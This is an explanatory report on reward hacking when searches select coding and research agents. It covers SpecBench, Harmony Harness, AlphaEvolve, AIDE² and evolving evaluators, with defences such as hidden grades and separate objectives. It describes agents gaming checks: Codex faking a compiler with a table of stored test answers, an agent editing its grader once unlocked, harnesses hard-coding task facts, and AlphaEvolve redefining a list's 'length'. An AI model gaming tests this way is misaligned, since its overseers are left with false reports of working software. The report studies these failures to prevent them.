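A warning must also be able to stop a launch. OpenAI promised in May 2025 to block launches over behavior problems even when A/B results look good, but the commercial pressure remained. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that aimed to raise daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, Altman asked for "better use of user signals", while a spokeswoman said the company balances user feedback with expert review. Slingshot's rule leaves less room for such pressure because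 it excludes candidates that fail the safety or sycophancy check before anyone compares how many users came back.

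## Experiments on search and reward hacking

A team that tests agents on live users rarely has a second measure of quality for every candidate. Code is easier to study because researchers can write extra tests and hide them from the search. In most of the experiments below, an automatic search keeps the best-scoring code or agent, and the researchers then check it with a measure the search did not use. Noise alone can inflate the scores in such a search, as the experiments with prompts showed. The hidden measures can also reveal whether the search picked candidates that exploit the tests.

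### Visible and hidden tests

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, had coding agents write 30 programs from written specifications. In the reference versions, the smallest program has about 1,500 lines and the largest, an operating-system kernel, about 110,000. The agents could run a set of visible tests, each of which checks one feature, such as joining two tables in a database. The hidden tests combine features, for example in a query that joins two tables and then groups and filters the result. The specification already requires everything that the hidden tests check. Zhao and colleagues define the reward hacking gap as

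$$\text{gap} = \text{visible pass rate} - \text{hidden pass rate}.$$

In about 2,000 runs with the coding agents Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, most visible pass rates were close to 100%, while hidden pass rates varied widely. The 90th percentile of the gap between the two rates grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. Size explains only about a fifth of the variation.

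Despite its name, the gap also includes failures caused by ordinary bugs. If each feature of a program works 95% of the time and faults are independent, the program passes 95% of visible tests that use one feature and 77% of hidden tests that use five. The gap is then 18 points even though nothing exploited the tests. Larger programs have more parts that must work together, so their gaps would grow even without exploitation. Less capable models also had larger gaps, which suggests that the gap comes more from a lack of skill than from an ability to exploit tests.

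Zhao and colleagues read some of the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. The most common fault was that features worked separately but not together. One database program handled each command with separate code that shared no information about the tables. It passed every visible test and 35% of the hidden ones.

A gap can also appear because the tests leave out part of the job. Zhao and colleagues tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. Their test suite was different from the one used in development. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all the extra failures involved faulty programs that a compiler should reject, because the development suite had checked only valid programs. A support agent selected only on questions that have an answer could similarly fail to indicate when it has no answer.

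Showing that selection favored gaming requires comparing the chosen program with one the search passed over, and one SpecBench run allows this comparison. Codex had to write a C compiler, and it wrote a real one that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a program that looked up each test program and returned the stored answer. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search kept it over the real compiler because its visible score was higher.

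This exploit had only memorized the old tests of single features, so it would also have failed new ones. Fresh data of the same kind therefore exposes memorization as well as luck. The database program would probably have passed new tests of single features, so only a different kind of test could reveal its fault.

### Longer searches and best-so-far selection

Zhao and colleagues compared three search methods. Linear revises one program repeatedly and returns the last version. Autoresearch does the same but returns the version with the best visible score. AIDE grows a tree of versions and builds on the highest-scoring one. If selecting on the visible score caused most of the gap, Linear should have the smallest gap.

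The results were mixed. With Claude Code, the gap was 43 to 48 points under all three programs. With Codex, Autoresearch had the largest gap and AIDE had the best hidden score. With OpenCode, AIDE had the largest gap. Selection may have mattered little because most visible scores were close to 100%, leaving few differences to select on. In the compiler run, by contrast, the visible scores were 53% and 97%.

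Longer searches did not reliably close the gap. Under AIDE and Linear, the typical gap rose late in the search, while under Autoresearch it stayed fairly flat. Showing the agents tests that combine features reduced the gap from 35 to 9 points on one database task but increased it by 25 points on the C compiler.

An earlier study, which Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix, found that longer searches had a clearer effect. Agents spent 100 steps speeding up GPU kernels, small programs that carry out one operation of a neural network on a graphics chip. The search measured each kernel's speed in isolation, and the researchers then measured how fast a whole model trained with it. The share of tasks with a gain in isolation exceeded the share with a gain in training by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100 steps.

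Part of this increase may come from tracking the best isolated score so far. That score can only rise, so more tasks show a gain as the search continues. Real speedups can also fail to show up in the larger measurement. If a kernel takes up 2% of the training time, doubling its speed shortens training by only 1%, which noise can easily hide.

In the same study, the models reviewed their own searches for signs of hacking after every improvement in the visible score. The hacking rate fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on kernels but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on ten algorithm-design problems, so self-review is an unreliable defense. The visible score on the algorithm-design problems used only a sample of the full test cases, so the hacking rate there also includes some results due to chance.

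### Agents evolved to write secure code

In *Harmony Harness*, Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite the harness of a coding agent. The agent had to complete code from real projects so that it passed functional tests and blocked a known attack. The search used 30 tasks. Another 60 stayed hidden, half with the same types of crash as the search tasks and half with new types. On the search tasks, the original agent met both requirements 46.7% of the time.

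In one variant of the search, the rewriting model could read the grader's raw error messages, and the search accepted any new harness that did not lower the functional pass rate. This variant scored 100% on both function and security. But Yu and colleagues read the winning harness's runs and found that its code was not secure. The harness had not edited the grader, because each run was in an isolated container and the researchers' software restored the scoring files after every change.

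Yu and colleagues blame the acceptance rule, which relied on the same tasks the model was using to improve the harness. However, this variant also gave the model the error messages, which may have mattered as much as the rule.

Yu and colleagues also ran the self-editing Darwin Gödel Machine with function and security merged into one score. Several of the resulting agents had facts about the search tasks hard-coded. One assumed that every fault was a read past the end of a block of memory, reached through the part of the program that decodes text. That assumption was right often enough on the search tasks for the search to keep it. The method's security score rose by 20 points on the search tasks but did not rise on tasks with new types of crash.

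In a third case, a harness that had won on the search tasks met both requirements on 35.0% of the 60 hidden tasks, compared with 43.3% for the original agent, a difference of five tasks that is within the noise. In the main comparison, the Darwin Gödel Machine and three versions of another search method scored between 43.3% and 50.0% on the same tasks, averaged over three runs, so none did worse than the original agent. The searches clearly overstated their progress, but there is little evidence that they made the agent worse overall.

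### Loopholes around a locked grader

When Yu and colleagues deliberately removed the container and stopped restoring the scoring files, the agent edited the grader, and the reported scores were 100% on every measure. Locking those files prevents this. The researchers also check that each new harness keeps its parent's internal tests, because deleting a failing test is easier than passing it.

A search can exploit a grader even when it cannot edit it. In AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs, the search cannot edit the user's evaluation function. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments with the system over three months, and describes reward hacking as a frequent failure. In one case, the system created a new kind of list and changed what its "length" meant. One mathematician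 recalled that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating".

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve also exploited graders that checked a condition only approximately. For example, if a function must be positive everywhere but the grader checks only certain points, the search can find a function that is negative between them.

Bäuerle and colleagues gave users an assistant that checked the evaluation function for known loopholes before a run. It caught many common loopholes, but new ones still appeared during the search. The mathematicians using it therefore tended to start with a short experiment, inspect the results, fix the function and try again. They still made real discoveries and published several papers.

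This approach suits mathematics because an expert can often check a finished construction without relying on the score. A support team has no equally easy way to learn whether thousands of customers got the right answer.

### Selecting agents on hidden grades

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, provide the main evidence that selection can go the other way. They work at Weco AI, the company behind SpecBench and AIDE. Their system, AIDE², improves a research agent as follows:

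1. An outer agent rewrites the research agent's code.
2. The new research agent works on a fixed set of tasks in machine learning, algorithm design and harness design, with a fixed budget. It sees a public score for each solution it tries.
3. It submits one solution for each task, and a program grades these on private data that the research agent never sees.
4. The rewrite replaces the incumbent only if its average private grade is higher.

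The main run lasted eight days and tried 99 rewrites. It accepted seven, and the incumbent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778.

Srikanth and colleagues then tested three agents from this run on GPU kernels, which had not been among the selection tasks. They used 38 pairs of a kernel and a model to train with it. A kernel counted as reward hacking if it ran more than 2% faster in isolation but then crashed in training or kept less than half of its speedup there. The rate was 55% for the original agent, 39% for the incumbent at step 47, 32% for the final agent, and 39% for a version that Weco's engineers had developed over two years.

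These rates correspond to 21, 15 and 12 of the 38 combinations. The fall from 21 to 12 is about two standard errors if the combinations are independent, but they may not be, because some could share a kernel. The final agent's advantage over the engineers' version is only three combinations, which could easily be due to chance. The hacking rates also come from a single line of agents. Srikanth and colleagues report no hacking rates for the two other complete runs, in which two and four rewrites were accepted.

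Srikanth and colleagues cannot say which rewrites caused the fall. The final agent's prompts include a reminder that private data will decide the score and that robust solutions are better. Its prompts are also up to about 50 times shorter, and it switches among five strategies, whereas the original always built on its top-scoring solution. A rule penalized suspiciously high scores, but it never changed which solution the agent chose. The fall may also have happened because the final agent writes better kernels, just as more capable models had smaller gaps in SpecBench.

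A comparison run that selected agents on their public scores would help settle whether the hidden grades reduced hacking. Without one, we can't rule out that any search that improved the agent would have had the same effect. The hidden grades did affect which agents survived. Across the three runs, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the incumbent on the public score, though some of these reversals were probably noise.

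The research agent could not see the private grades, but the outer agent read those of all earlier rewrites. The final grade of 0.778 is the best of up to 100, so luck has probably inflated it. The seven accepted rewrites raised the grade by an average of about 0.011 each, and Srikanth and colleagues consider differences of 0.004 to 0.007 small compared with the variation between runs. The final agent also beat the original on all four benchmarks that played no part in the selection, which is better evidence of real improvement.

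One of the changes affected the grading. The scoring script for one task crashed on all its test cases whenever a single case failed, and the final agent included a patch to prevent this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it. But the patch probably raised the agent's own grade too, and it shows that an agent could change how it was scored, including in less helpful ways.

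### Guardrails and separate objectives

A team can also select on more than one measure. Yu and colleagues compared several rules for accepting a new harness. The table shows the percentage of the 30 search tasks on which the resulting agent met each requirement, averaged over three runs.

| Acceptance rule | Function | Security | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 66.7 | 56.7 | 46.7 |
| Function must improve | 73.3 | 60.0 | 56.7 |
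| Security must stay above a minimum | 70.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Weighted sum of the two | 70.0 | 73.3 | 70.0 |
| Separate objectives (full Harmony Harness) | 76.7 | 93.3 | 76.7 |

The rule with a minimum level works like a guardrail metric. It raised security by only 3.3 points because it treats all harnesses above the minimum as equally secure. This is reasonable if the team only wants to prevent a known harm. For example, Slingshot's check for sycophancy barred a flattering version of its chatbot and did not need to make the other versions more honest.

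A weighted sum rewards improvement on both measures, but it also lets a gain in function make up for a loss in security. Harmony Harness keeps several harnesses at once, each for a different balance between the two. For each balance, the search prefers the harness with the smallest value of

$$\max\big(\lambda_F\,(z_F-F),\;\lambda_S\,(z_S-S)\big).$$

Here $F$ and $S$ are the harness's function and security scores, $z_F$ and $z_S$ are the best scores found so far, and $\lambda_F$ and $\lambda_S$ weight the two objectives. With equal weights, only the larger shortfall from these best scores counts, so passing more functional tests cannot make up for insecure code.

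The full system met both requirements on 76.7% of the 60 hidden tasks, compared with 43.3% for the original agent. Its security score rose by 36.6 points on the search tasks and by 20.0 on tasks with new types of crash, so a little over half of the gain carried over.

Separate objectives explain only part of this success, as Yu and colleagues accept. Harmony Harness also separates general changes from those that suit one benchmark, and it plans a different workflow for each task. Without these two components, the search scored 63.3% on the search tasks, less than the weighted sum in the table. The table is also weak evidence about gaming, because it covers only the tasks used in the search.

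Measuring two things separately doesn't help if the search can exploit both tests. The variant with perfect scores got 100% on separate tests of function and security.

### Evaluators that change with the agents

Replacing the evaluator from time to time could stop agents from relying on its weaknesses. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) divide a search into periods. Within each period, one evaluator, itself an AI agent, scores all the work, while the search produces rival evaluators and tests them against known answers, such as human grades. At the end of the period, the best evaluator takes over. The program then deletes the scores that depended on the old one, so an agent can't keep an advantage gained from the old evaluator's mistakes.

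The clearest correction involved AI reviewers of scientific papers. A reviewer from an ordinary search accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted AI-written and human-written papers at similar rates, around 30%, and was still right about 80% of the papers with known decisions. However, equal rates are fair only if the two groups of papers are equally good, and the new reviewers were rewarded for rejecting the AI-written papers regardless of quality.

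It is harder to tell whether the papers themselves improved. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of the papers from a writing agent that had evolved with changing reviewers, compared with 21.8% from an agent found by an ordinary search of similar cost. But the acceptance rate for the first agent's papers ranged from 2% to 81% depending on the reviewer, and no human reviewed them.

On mathematical proofs, an agent that evolved with changing graders scored 4.33 out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a hand-designed agent. The grading panel included a grader from the search that produced the evolved agent. Without that grader, the scores were 4.03 and 4.08. This would be expected if the evolved agent had learned to score well with that grader in particular, although the differences are smaller than the standard errors of about 0.4.

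The method also helped on programming tasks, where Iacob and colleagues used an evolving code reviewer alongside ordinary tests. The resulting agent passed 82.1% of hidden tasks, compared with 75.0% for an agent found by searching without the reviewer. The higher pass rate is evidence of better work, but none of these results measures reward hacking directly.

In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues warn that evaluators and agents that adapt to each other often come to share blind spots. Iacob and colleagues guard against this by testing evaluators on answers that the agents cannot influence. This protects only against problems that those answers cover. If a support team checked its evaluator against last year's expert judgments, it could miss a trick that its agents discovered this year. Adding examples that fooled earlier evaluators, as was done with the papers, helps once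 someone has noticed the trick.

### When selection favored gaming

Selection favored gaming most clearly when an exploit scored higher than the best honest solution. The table of stored answers won because the real compiler passed only 53% of the visible tests, and it would have lost to one that passed 98%. Gaming is therefore most likely to win on tasks the agent cannot yet do well, which fits the larger gaps for large programs and weak models.

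Whether the search can study the tests used to select candidates also matters. The harness with a perfect score came from a search that read the grader's error messages for the same tasks. In AIDE², the research agents never saw the data used to grade them, and hacking fell, but the cause is uncertain because the experiment lacked a comparison. The hidden measure should also cover what the visible one misses, as SpecBench's tests of combined features did.

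A support team could apply this by letting its optimizer read conversations and resolution rates from one group of customers, while experts judge how many problems each candidate solved for another group. The only feedback the optimizer would get from the second group is whether the team accepted the candidate, which reveals less than the grades in AIDE².

Expert judgments are expensive, however, and small samples reintroduce the winner's curse. If experts read 200 conversations for each of 20 candidates, the difference between two candidates has a standard error of about 4.6 points. If they instead read 2,000 conversations each for the top scorer and the incumbent, the total is still 4,000, but the standard error falls to about 1.4 points. The team can therefore use the resolution rate to choose a finalist and expert judgments to decide whether it replaces the incumbent.
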